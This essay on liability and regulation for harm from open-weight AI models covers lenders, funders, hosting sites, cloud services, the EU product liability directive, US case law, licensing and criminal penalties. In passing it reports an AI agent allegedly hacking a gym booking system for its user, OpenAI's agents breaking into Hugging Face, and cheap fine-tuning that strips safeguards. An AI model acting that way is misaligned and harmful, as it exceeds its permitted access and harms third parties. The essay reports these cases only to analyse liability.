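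An AI start-up could borrow against its processors in the same way. The argument for paying victims first is that lenders choose their borrowers and can charge for risk, while victims have no say in the loan. Paying victims first also removes one reason to borrow, because a loan no longer keeps assets out of victims' reach. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) describes three Canadian cases in which courts put safety or clean-up costs ahead of lenders' claims. In one, a bankrupt sawmill had polluted its land, and the court ranked only the bankruptcy trustee's fees ahead of the clean-up.

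However, this reform can reduce care for the same reason that lender liability can. In Che and Spier's example, a taxi owner borrows $300 for a permit and will earn another $200. Taking care costs the owner $18 of effort and cuts the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20 to 10 per cent. The table shows how much the lender would demand if it expected the owner to be careful.

| Rule | Repayment if no accident | What the owner could lose | Saving from care | Is care worth $18? |
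|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender paid first, owner borrows $300 | $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| Lender paid first, owner borrows $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Victims paid first | $333 | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| Lender liable for the victim's whole loss | $400 | $100 | $10 | No |
| Lender paid first on up to $300 only | $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |

An owner who can borrow without limit will borrow $500, spend or hide the extra $200, and have nothing left to lose. Che and Spier therefore recommend the last rule, which pays the lender before victims only up to the amount the business needs. Victims come before any further debt, so the owner gains nothing by borrowing more. A court could apply this rule to a start-up by allowing secured loans for the processors it needed. The rule would make no difference to a collective that trains on donated computers, because it has nothing to borrow against.

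### Which suppliers could act on the risk

Almost any harmful project has many suppliers. Hay and Spier mention the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for which Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel from a Conoco service station and a rented Ryder truck. They leave open whether such suppliers should pay. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against makers of the fertiliser. Making suppliers liable makes a model's release safer only if they can recognise the danger and then charge for it, set conditions or refuse to help.

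Grant-makers are in the best position to do this, because they read a project's plans before they pay and can hold back the last instalment until they see test results. They cannot charge for the risk, because nobody repays a grant, but this also avoids Pitchford's problem. In the worked example, strict liability capped at $84 million, about a twelfth of the possible harm, would be enough to make a grant-maker pay for the $500,000 of tests itself.

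A large donor of computing power has similar influence. The Huang foundation, Marin's donor, could in principle ask for tests of intermediate versions and stop the supply if the results were alarming. Someone who contributes one machine to a permissionless network has much less. If one of Covenant-72B's peers had left over safety concerns, another could have taken its place.

Cloud suppliers can charge for risk, and they know who pays for a machine and how long it runs. They may not know what the customer is training. A supplier that rented a machine to one Covenant peer would have seen only a small part of the run. Small fine-tuning jobs are even harder to judge. Suppose one $200 job in every 100,000 leads to a release with $10 million of expected harm. A liable supplier that could not tell the jobs apart would have to add $100 to the price of each one. Many students would give up their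 projects, while a determined criminal would pay the $300. Liability for cloud suppliers therefore makes more sense for large training runs, where a supplier can afford to ask questions. (Cloud companies also run finished models for customers, which gives them other ways to prevent harm.)

Token holders help fund a network indirectly, because the token's value determines how much contributors earn. Most holders know little about any particular model, and a single holder cannot stop a release. If holders became liable, the token's price would probably fall, but this would penalise every project on the network, including the careful ones. The case for liability is stronger for large holders who help decide what the network trains. Whether courts could treat ordinary holders as business partners is a separate legal question.

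### Small donors and rich backers

Liability could deter small donors without making releases safer. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to a project with a $1 million budget. If donors shared damages in proportion to their gifts, this donor would owe $1 million after a $1 billion disaster. If an untested release had a 1% chance of causing that disaster, the donor's expected cost would be $10,000, ten times the gift. The risk would be far greater if any donor could owe the full damages. Few people would give on those terms, and most small donors have no power to demand tests.

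The law could exempt small gifts or cap each donor's liability. With a cap of ten times the gift, the same donor would owe at most $10,000, and the expected cost would be $100. An exemption would need to count gifts from related donors together. Otherwise, a large funder could avoid liability by splitting its grant into small gifts.

Upstream liability could also favour groups with rich corporate backers. Boyer and Laffont describe a model by Boyd and Ingberman in which retailers share liability for the products they sell. Wealthy retailers then prefer wealthy manufacturers, and poor retailers buy from poor manufacturers, because neither can pay much if something goes wrong. Foundations might likewise support only AI developers with substantial assets of their own. Poorer developers could turn to anonymous backers, or use a base model from a company that courts cannot easily reach, such as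 Moonshot AI.

One reply is that poor groups already have an unfair advantage, because other people bear most of the harm they cause. That argument is weaker for a group whose work mainly benefits strangers. A government could help such groups by paying for their tests or insurance. Boyer and Laffont similarly suggest combining partial liability with a subsidy.

A negligence standard would also reduce the advantage of having a rich backer. If courts applied it to funders, as Ramakrishnan would to developers, a foundation that insisted on reasonable tests would owe nothing. It would pay $500,000 to test the example release, which many foundations could afford, instead of facing a $1 billion claim. But somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded model for $200 does not need a foundation, so the only upstream party with money may be the company that published the original weights.

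## The view that hosts, cloud services and deployers should pay

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for $200 may have no funder, but the fine-tuned model still has to reach users. A site such as Hugging Face stores the files, cloud companies run the model for paying customers, and businesses build it into their products. Supporters of downstream liability would make these companies pay for harm that the developer cannot pay for. Courts can usually find them, many have money, and some earn income from the model. They also handle the finished model, so they can test it before passing it on.

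### Gatekeepers

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman named this kind of rule "gatekeeper liability" and defined it in *Gatekeepers* (1986) as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. For example, an American public company needs an accountant's approval for its annual report, so an honest accountant can block a fraud by withholding approval. The accountant is liable for failing to stop the fraud, not merely for being richer than the client.

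Gatekeeper liability works well if the gatekeeper can recognise misconduct at a reasonable cost and the wrongdoer cannot easily bypass the gatekeeper. A company has to use an accountant, but an uploader rejected by one hosting site can try another or share the file over BitTorrent.

In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) lists some known flaws of this approach. Gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and they depend on income from the clients they are supposed to watch. A cloud company has this conflict of interest whenever a suspicious customer is also a large one. Major transactions also involve several gatekeepers, and with an open model, the hosting site and the cloud company might each assume that the other had run the tests.

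### When a platform's sellers cannot pay

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, worked out how much a platform should pay when the sellers who use it to reach the public are judgment-proof. In their model, the platform charges sellers a fee each time they reach a user. Some sellers are safe and others are harmful, and the platform cannot tell them apart unless it pays for screening, which finds and blocks some of the harmful ones.

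Suppose a harmful seller gains $40 from each contact with a user and has a 50 per cent chance of doing $100 of harm. A safe seller gains $20 and has a 10 per cent chance of doing the same harm. On average, each contact with the harmful seller therefore costs society $10, while each contact with the safe seller benefits society by $10.

If sellers cannot pay for the harm they cause, a higher fee does not keep the harmful ones out, because they gain more from each contact and the safe sellers would leave first. The platform charges $20, the most a safe seller will pay, and both kinds join. Whether the platform then screens them depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

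| What the platform pays per $100 of harm | Platform's average result from a harmful contact | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Gains $20 | None |
| $40 | Breaks even | None |
| $60 | Loses $10 | The best amount |
| $100 | Loses $30 | Too much |

At $60, the platform loses as much as society does from a harmful contact, so it spends the right amount on preventing one. At $100, it would spend up to $30 to prevent a $10 loss to society.

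In general, let d be the harm and w the damages a seller can pay. Let α be a seller's gain from each contact and θ the chance that the contact causes harm, with the subscript b for harmful sellers and g for safe ones. The two kinds of seller gain equally from joining when they can pay

ŵ = (α_b − α_g) / (θ_b − θ_g),

which is $50 in the example. If sellers can pay less than that, the platform should pay

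d − w − (1 − θ_g/θ_b)(ŵ − w).

With penniless sellers, this comes to 100 − 0.8 × 50, or $60.

Harmful sellers are easier to keep out when sellers can pay more than $50. If they can pay $80, a safe seller expects to keep $12 of its gain after damages, and a harmful one expects to keep nothing. A $12 fee keeps the harmful sellers out, so the platform doesn't need to screen. If sellers can pay for all the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable.

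The case for making the platform pay only part of the harm depends on counting the harmful seller's $40 as a benefit to society. That may be reasonable for a business selling a risky gadget, but few people would count a blackmailer's gain. If that gain is excluded, a harmful contact costs society the full $50, and even a platform that pays for all the harm will screen too little.

Screening can also block harmless sellers by mistake. Hua and Spier found that this possibility never lowers the best level of liability and can raise it, because a platform that loses fees whenever it blocks a safe seller is reluctant to screen. A site that hosts models for free loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless one. For such a site, the possibility of mistakes may well lower the best level of liability, because heavy liability would cause it to remove too much.

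Liability is less necessary when a platform's users choose each purchase and understand the risk, because they will pay less on a dangerous site. But the people a criminal harms with an open model usually had no part in downloading it, and Hua and Spier's case for liability is strongest for such bystanders. Spier and Van Loo add in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) that platforms can now use AI to monitor activity, which makes screening more feasible than it once was.

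### European product liability

The European Union will soon apply a version of downstream liability to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its preamble lists AI systems as software it covers. The directive does not mention weights, and it excludes "mere source code", so a court may have to decide whether a file of weights is a product on its own.

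The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, nonprofits that supply such software normally qualify, and putting it on an open repository counts as placing it on the market only if this is part of a commercial activity. A supplier loses the exemption by charging a price or by collecting personal data for most purposes. A company that gives its weights away to win customers may also be liable, because commercial supply can be free of charge.

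A volunteer lab is therefore usually exempt, but a business that builds the lab's model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model. If a company sells a tutoring app based on a volunteer lab's model, and a defect in the model causes a child a recognised psychiatric injury, the family can claim compensation from the company even if it was not careless. The company cannot avoid this liability by contract, and the directive gives it no claim against the lab.

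This gives the company a reason to test the model or choose one that somebody else has tested. If many businesses want the same model, they could share the cost of the tests, which is $500,000 in the worked example. But a small app company may have no more money than the lab, in which case the rule only moves the judgment-proof problem from the lab to the app company.

Fine-tuners can also become liable. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance or purpose in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. The definition sets no minimum amount of computing, so a $200 job that removes a model's safeguards could qualify. By contrast,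 Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such cheap changes fall below the EU AI Act's threshold for treating a modifier as a model provider. The directive would not normally cover a hobbyist who uploads the modified model for free either.

Hosting sites are less likely to be liable. A distributor becomes liable if a victim asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. This rule covers an online marketplace only if the marketplace lets consumers buy from traders and makes it look as though the marketplace, or someone under its control, is the supplier. A site where strangers share free models under their own usernames does neither. If the rule did cover such sites, it would help when developers are anonymous, because a site would have to know its uploaders or pay in their place.

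The directive also leaves out many of the losses that AI models cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. A firm that loses a week's sales to a cyberattack has no claim. Nor does someone whose only complaint is a breach of privacy, so a woman who finds AI-generated sexual images of herself would have to show a recognised psychiatric injury and a defect in the model. The directive also would not compensate the gym customer in an Australian case that Axios describes, who lost a place in a full class after an AI agent allegedly hacked the booking system to get its user in.

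### National laws behind schedule

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, and many will be late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

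Victims generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, they will have to use the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Rules for distributors may also differ between countries. Denmark proposes to keep its rule that, once a victim has proved the defect and the harm, a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. The directive generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient than its terms. Reed Smith notes that whether this prohibition applies to the Danish rule may become an important issue when distributors defend claims.

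The European Commission withdrew a second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that somebody's carelessness with an AI system caused harm. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). By October 2026 the parliament's centrist parties were arguing over whether to bring AI liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

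### Intermediaries in American law

The American case closest to the downstream view is *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), in which a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a hoverboard that caught fire. An overseas seller had listed the hoverboard on Amazon and shipped it straight to the buyer, and Amazon never handled it. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), the court relied on Amazon's part in the sale, such as taking the order.

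The court also drew on an older argument that shops should be liable for defective goods because a shop may be the only business in the supply chain that an injured person can reach. Victims of an anonymous developer are in the same position. On prevention, the court added that Amazon was well placed to reduce accidents cheaply.

*Loomis* is weak support, though, for holding a site that hosts weights liable. Hugging Face takes no order and no payment when someone downloads a free model, and American courts have not settled whether weights are a product. Courts elsewhere have also disagreed with California's. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was not a seller of goods that other companies listed on its site.

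A hosting site would also rely on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. Courts have allowed some defective-product claims against Amazon despite Section 230, because those claims concerned its role in selling goods. A claim that a free site should have removed a dangerous file looks much more like a complaint about publishing. Section 230 would probably protect the site from most claims over weights that others uploaded, although no leading case has decided the point. Section 230 offers less protection to a company that runs a model, since the company's own computers help create the output.

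Two Supreme Court decisions limit claims that a company helped somebody else do wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and failing to remove it did not amount to knowingly helping with the attack. A site that hosts models for anyone to download could make the same argument after a criminal downloads one, even if it knew that some of its users were criminals.

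*Cox v. Sony* concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers after record companies had repeatedly reported them for copying music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. The companies could prove that intent by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or had tailored its service to it.

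*Cox* is a copyright case, but judges may well follow its reasoning in other areas of law. That reasoning would help a general site such as Hugging Face, even if the site had ignored complaints. A site that advertised models for undressing real people in photographs would be in a much worse position, because it would have designed its service around the harm.

Neither decision rules out a claim that the site itself was careless. But American courts seldom require a business to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and the victim would still have to overcome a Section 230 defense. Unless Congress changes the law, a free hosting site has little reason to fear having to pay for harm caused by a model whose uploader has no money.

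Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Hua and Spier note, a platform can avoid liability for illegal content only while it doesn't know the content is there. A victim's complaint therefore gives a hosting site a strong reason to act, but the rule may also discourage the site from looking for dangerous models on its own.

### The hosting order the White House considered

In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who did not want regulation to hold back innovation stopped the order before the president issued it. The report rests on one unnamed source, and nobody has published a draft of the order.

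The order would have made it easier to collect damages from China, because an American cloud company that offered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would have been liable in Moonshot's place. But nobody can yet prove that a large model contains no hidden flaw, so no company could honestly give the guarantee. Cautious companies would have dropped the models, with much the same effect as a ban.

Making hosts pay also suits a security breach at the company running a model better than misuse by strangers. If a flaw in Kimi K3 exposed a customer's data, the cloud company running it could pay. But if a criminal downloaded the weights and ran them at home, no American host would have been involved after the download.

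### Whether responsibility should follow control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, objects to putting everyone's liability on a single party. In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on his website dri.es, he argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Developers choose how to train and test a model, businesses choose what data and tools to connect it to, and users choose whether to commit a crime with it. He writes that the Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the site runs on its code.

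On this view, it is unfair to make a hosting site pay just because the developer can't. The site did not train the model or decide to misuse it, and its wealth does not make it more to blame.

Supporters of gatekeeper liability can reply that the site controls access. Buytaert himself says that a repository decides which security checks to run on files and which access restrictions to enforce. He also cites with approval the rule in many American states that a bar is liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar could have refused the drink, even though it does not control how the customer drives.

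This reply justifies requiring the site to take reasonable precautions where it has control, but not making it pay for everything the developer cannot. A site that ran sensible checks and still missed a dangerous model would owe nothing under Buytaert's principle but the whole shortfall under strict liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, takes a position close to Buytaert's. She told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

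How much a host's control matters depends on what a user can do without the host. This varies considerably between a hosting site, a cloud service and a private copy.

### A hosting site

By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to figures Gomes cites. Suppose 20 of them are as dangerous as the untested release in the worked example, and their uploaders have no money. The expected harm from those 20 models would total $200 million. An automated test costs $5 a model and catches 16 of the 20, but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless models. A person can check each flagged model for $500 and correct nearly all of those mistakes.

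| What the site does | Cost to the site | Expected harm prevented | Harmless models lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | None |
| Tests every model and deletes those flagged | $10 million | $160 million | 20,000 |
| Tests every model and checks those flagged | $20 million | $160 million | Almost none |

A site with no liability has no financial reason to test anything. A site that had to pay for only a tenth of the harm would save $16 million by testing, so it would run the tests. But it would then delete every flagged model, because checking them would cost another $10 million and the site earns almost nothing from each free model. If the 20,000 harmless models among them were worth an average of $1,000 each to their users, the public would lose $20 million to save the site $10 million.

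Raising the site's liability would not fix this, because the site would still have no reason to restore harmless models. A negligence rule could help if it excused sites that both tested and checked, because the careful site would then spend $20 million and owe nothing. The law could also give uploaders a right of appeal.

These figures hold only if refused models do not reappear elsewhere. If half of the dangerous models did reappear, on other sites or over BitTorrent, testing would prevent only $80 million of harm. Checks also prevent much more harm before the first download, because downloaded copies can keep circulating, as those of Kilcher's 4chan model did.

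Screening is far easier for some harms than for others. A site needs expensive tests and expert judgment to find out whether a language model could help someone make a weapon. The image-model variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted are easier to screen because uploaders generally label them with the name of the person depicted so that others can find them. Public sites supplied millions of those downloads, so removing the files from these sites could prevent a great deal of harm even if determined users found copies elsewhere. The federal Take It Down Act already requires many platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours of a valid complaint, but it doesn't cover the models that make them.

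A hosting site may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, but most of that value reflected expected future income, which a $1 billion judgment could destroy. A much smaller judgment would bankrupt many smaller sites, so they have too little reason to screen, much like the developers whose files they host.

### A cloud service that runs the model

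A cloud service that runs an open model for a fee has much the same control over its users as a company with a closed model. Unlike a free hosting site, it can also raise its price to cover the risk. Europe's new directive covers software whether people download it or use it online, so a company that sells access to a volunteer lab's model under its own brand would probably be liable for defects as the manufacturer.

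This applies only to a service that runs the model itself. A company that only rents out machines may not know that a customer has installed a model, and monitoring everything the customer does would destroy the privacy that businesses pay for.

Suppose one service's customers would cause $1 million of expected harm a year, and monitoring that costs $200,000 would stop 70 per cent of it. A liable service would monitor, because that would cut its expected liability by $700,000. But some of the customers it blocks will download the weights and do the same harm by running the model themselves. If half of them do, monitoring prevents only $350,000 of harm, which is still worth the cost. If more than about 71 per cent do, monitoring costs more than the harm it prevents. The service would still monitor, because it no longer pays for the harm those people cause.

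Probably only a small share of careless customers and casual misusers would leave hosted services, because running a large model privately takes some skill and expensive hardware. People planning serious crimes have the strongest reason to leave.

### A criminal with a private copy

Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run smaller models on their own computers. Gomes points out that this removes the monitoring a cloud service could provide. He adds that liability gives commercial companies a reason to be careful but does not deal with non-commercial misuse.

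If a criminal runs a private copy, no cloud service or deploying business has taken part in the crime. The criminal is liable but probably cannot pay. A victim could try to sue the site that supplied the download, but would face the legal difficulties already described. If the criminal got the file over BitTorrent, there is no such site to sue.

The EU directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent. Under the directive, these schemes should preferably not use public money, so a country might charge hosts and cloud companies a levy. That could help some victims, but a flat levy would not make anyone more careful, because a company would pay the same whether or not it tested its models.

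Downstream liability can still reduce the risk from private copies if it changes what the developer does before release. In the worked example, testing costs $500,000 and prevents $6 million of expected harm. Even if only a tenth of that harm would pass through cloud services and commercial products, testing would save those companies $600,000, so they would gain by paying for it together. They could offer to do so and announce that they will carry only models tested before publication. A volunteer lab that wants its work widely used would then have a reason to accept, though an uploader who only wants the file to circulate would not.

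## The view that dangerous releases must be stopped in advance

An uploader who only wants a model to circulate can refuse free safety tests, and the threat of damages does little to deter someone with no money. Some researchers and politicians therefore want a public authority to examine hazardous models before release and block any that look too dangerous.

Their argument also applies to rich developers. Even the largest company could be judgment-proof if its model helped somebody start a pandemic, because the harm could exceed what any company could pay. Damages also come too late to undo a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, because we may learn that a model was dangerous only after people have downloaded and misused it.

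A government can restrict access to a closed model after its release and later lift the restriction. In 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The department lifted the restriction in June and Anthropic restored access, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, a similar order would not have affected the copies people already had.

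### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. By regulation he meant rules that people must follow whether or not they ever cause harm. The last column of the table applies these considerations to the collective with $200,000.

| Consideration | Favours liability when | Favours regulation when | Better for the collective |
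|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The developer knows more than officials | Officials know more than the developer | Depends on the kind of harm |
| Ability to pay | The developer can pay for all the harm | The harm exceeds the developer's assets | Regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find the developer and prove their case | Victims probably cannot | Regulation |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts hear few cases | Checks are cheap | Liability, unless the rule covers few models |

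Liability makes good use of what developers know about their models if they can pay for the harm. Suppose some models could cause $1 billion of harm, as in the worked example, and others only $10 million. Testing a model costs $500,000, but it prevents $6 million of expected harm from a more dangerous model and only $60,000 from a safer one. Under liability, rich developers who know which kind they have will test only the more dangerous models. An official who cannot tell them apart must require tests for all models or none, and testing them all wastes $440,000 on each safer model. The collective would test neither kind, even if it knew which it had, so its knowledge is no reason to prefer liability.

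Developers and users may not collectively know more than officials about a model's dangers. They are probably the best judges of whether a tutoring app gives children bad advice, but government specialists may know much more about which laboratory instructions would help somebody make a weapon, and some of that knowledge is secret. Officials, like insurers, can also test a model's weights before release.

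The best argument for liability is its lower administrative cost. Courts spend money only after somebody sues, but a testing rule costs money for every model it covers. Giving the $500,000 test to each of the two million public models on Hugging Face would cost $1 trillion. The test would be worth requiring only if at least one in twelve of the covered models were as dangerous as the one in the worked example, assuming the rest were harmless. Regulators therefore need a cheap way to pick out the few models worth testing.

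In a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that combining liability with regulation is often better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of damages leads some people with unusually dangerous projects to do more than the minimum. That threat hardly affects the collective, which would do only what the regulator required, so in theory the poorest developers need the strictest rules.

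### Tests, staged releases and licences

A pre-release test would check for specified abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a pathogen. An open-weight model would have to pass with its refusal training removed, because recipients can remove that training cheaply. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a pass, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers should publish an advanced model's weights. A company can publish a model's weights after very little evaluation, even if another company thinks that model is too dangerous to publish.

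Özcan and colleagues want how openly a developer releases a model to depend on how much evidence there is that the model is safe. In a staged release, for example, a developer could first run the model on its own servers, then give the weights to a few vetted researchers, and publish them only if neither stage revealed a serious danger. The developer could still withdraw the model during the first stage. After that, it would have to trust the researchers not to leak the weights.

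A poor collective would find this hard to afford, because during the first stage it would have to pay for its users' computing or find a sponsor.

Licensing would make it illegal to release certain models without permission. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for some AI developers. Under the framework from Blumenthal's office, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment and reporting incidents. An oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence.

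A licensing rule puts more pressure on poor developers than damages do, because the authority can punish an unlicensed release even if no harm follows. In the worked example, the collective expects to lose only $2,000 in damages. If the authority caught half of all unlicensed releases and fined the developers everything they had, the collective would expect to lose about $100,000 by releasing without a license.

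Even that is less than the $500,000 of effort that testing takes. The collective would give up the release if it valued releasing the model at less than about $100,000, and would otherwise publish without a licence. The authority would probably have to run the tests itself to get a safer release instead of no release. For a model like the one in the example, the tests would be a good use of public money because they prevent $6 million of expected harm.

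Somebody must also apply for the licence. The law could require a network to name a person responsible for the release, which would give officials and victims someone to contact. But people who did not want that role would have a reason to publish anonymously.

### Injunctions

A court can also forbid a particular release in advance by issuing an injunction, which can work on people without money because a judge can jail anyone who disobeys it. But a court can act only if someone learns about the planned release and brings evidence that serious harm is likely. Marin announced its large training run when it began, so an objector would have had time to go to court, but an anonymous uploader gives no warning. A judge might also think a 1 per cent chance of disaster is too small to justify an order.

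American courts would have to consider free speech too. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but it allowed the order because the order targeted what the program did. Others had already copied DeCSS, and it remained easy to find online.

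### Criminal penalties

Prison can deter people who have nothing to lose in a civil court. Suppose the collective's leader could either do the $500,000 of testing or publish without it and face a 50 per cent chance of prison. The leader would do the testing if prison seemed at least as bad as losing $1 million. No fine could have that effect on someone with only $200,000. If the chance of conviction were only 5 per cent, prison would have to seem as bad as losing $10 million, though a smaller threat might still persuade the leader to abandon the release.

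Prosecutors need a defendant they can identify, and for serious crimes they usually have to prove a guilty state of mind. Recklessness, for example, generally means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A volunteer who never tested a model might truthfully say they did not know it was dangerous. A developer who ran the tests, saw alarming results and published anyway would be easier to convict, so a crime of reckless release could discourage testing.

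A law against unlicensed release would largely avoid this problem. Prosecutors could show that the defendant knowingly published a model without the required licence, and would not have to prove what the defendant thought about the risk.

Prosecutors must normally prove the guilt of each member of a group separately. Somebody who lent a machine to Covenant-72B's training run may have known nothing about the model's dangers and had no say in its release. The law sometimes holds managers responsible for offences they did not know about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over shipments of adulterated and mislabelled drugs, without proof that he knew about them. He ran the company and could have prevented the shipments. A network with no central operator may have nobody in that position.

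### The Hawley–Murphy proposal

Two senators want to use civil and criminal law against AI developers. On 29 September 2026 Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He said it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day he chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents, held after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

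Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, named the bill the AI Agent Accountability Act. Reports differ on whether they had introduced it by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only a plan to do so. In Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators "announced" legislation to hold the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

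It is unclear whether the bill would cover open releases. Hawley spoke about companies that make a product recklessly. A volunteer lab might also count as a developer if someone used its published weights to build a hacking agent, but the person who ran the agent would be a more obvious defendant. If the lab did count, a civil suit could recover no more than the lab's assets, so the criminal part of the bill would matter more.

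At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that prosecutors might struggle to apply hacking laws to AI agents. Those laws often require proof of intent, a standard lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

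LaCasse reports that Ohm also suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that victims could sue an agent's developer or deployer. The Act already allows some lawsuits but rules out claims over negligently designed software. Ohm's changes could make it easier to win damages from OpenAI, but they would not help a victim collect from a group with only $200,000.

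### American policy on tests and open models

The federal government has so far relied mainly on companies' cooperation. Shortly before a House hearing on 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to frontier models, according to Legis1. Democrats at the hearing called a voluntary approach dangerously inadequate.

In August the White House settled the details of its AI framework in a document it did not plan to publish. Companies can submit closed models for government review, but the framework does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Nobody can recall open models once they are released.

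Officials have considered separate measures against Chinese models. Besides the draft order on hosting, they discussed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. They also considered supply-chain restrictions and an official warning against using the models, but had not settled on an approach as of August.

A ban would mostly affect people who obey it. American businesses would stop using Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, while a criminal with a downloaded copy could keep using it. Lawful users could lose a lot, because the best open models are largely also the best Chinese models, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios.

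Congress has considered compulsory rules. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment and would penalise those that did not (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). They also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

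In a 16 September letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent evaluations and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws. On 7 October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

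The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would leave out poor developers. According to Rep. Lieu's office, it would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The computing power for Covenant-72B cost perhaps a fiftieth of that $100 million at most. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, but a company that had published its model's weights could shut down only the copies it ran itself.

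The White House accord of 29 September also concerns large companies. AI industry executives signed it, and it sets out controls and audits that companies should adopt. Roll Call reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It places no duties on a volunteer lab or an anonymous network.

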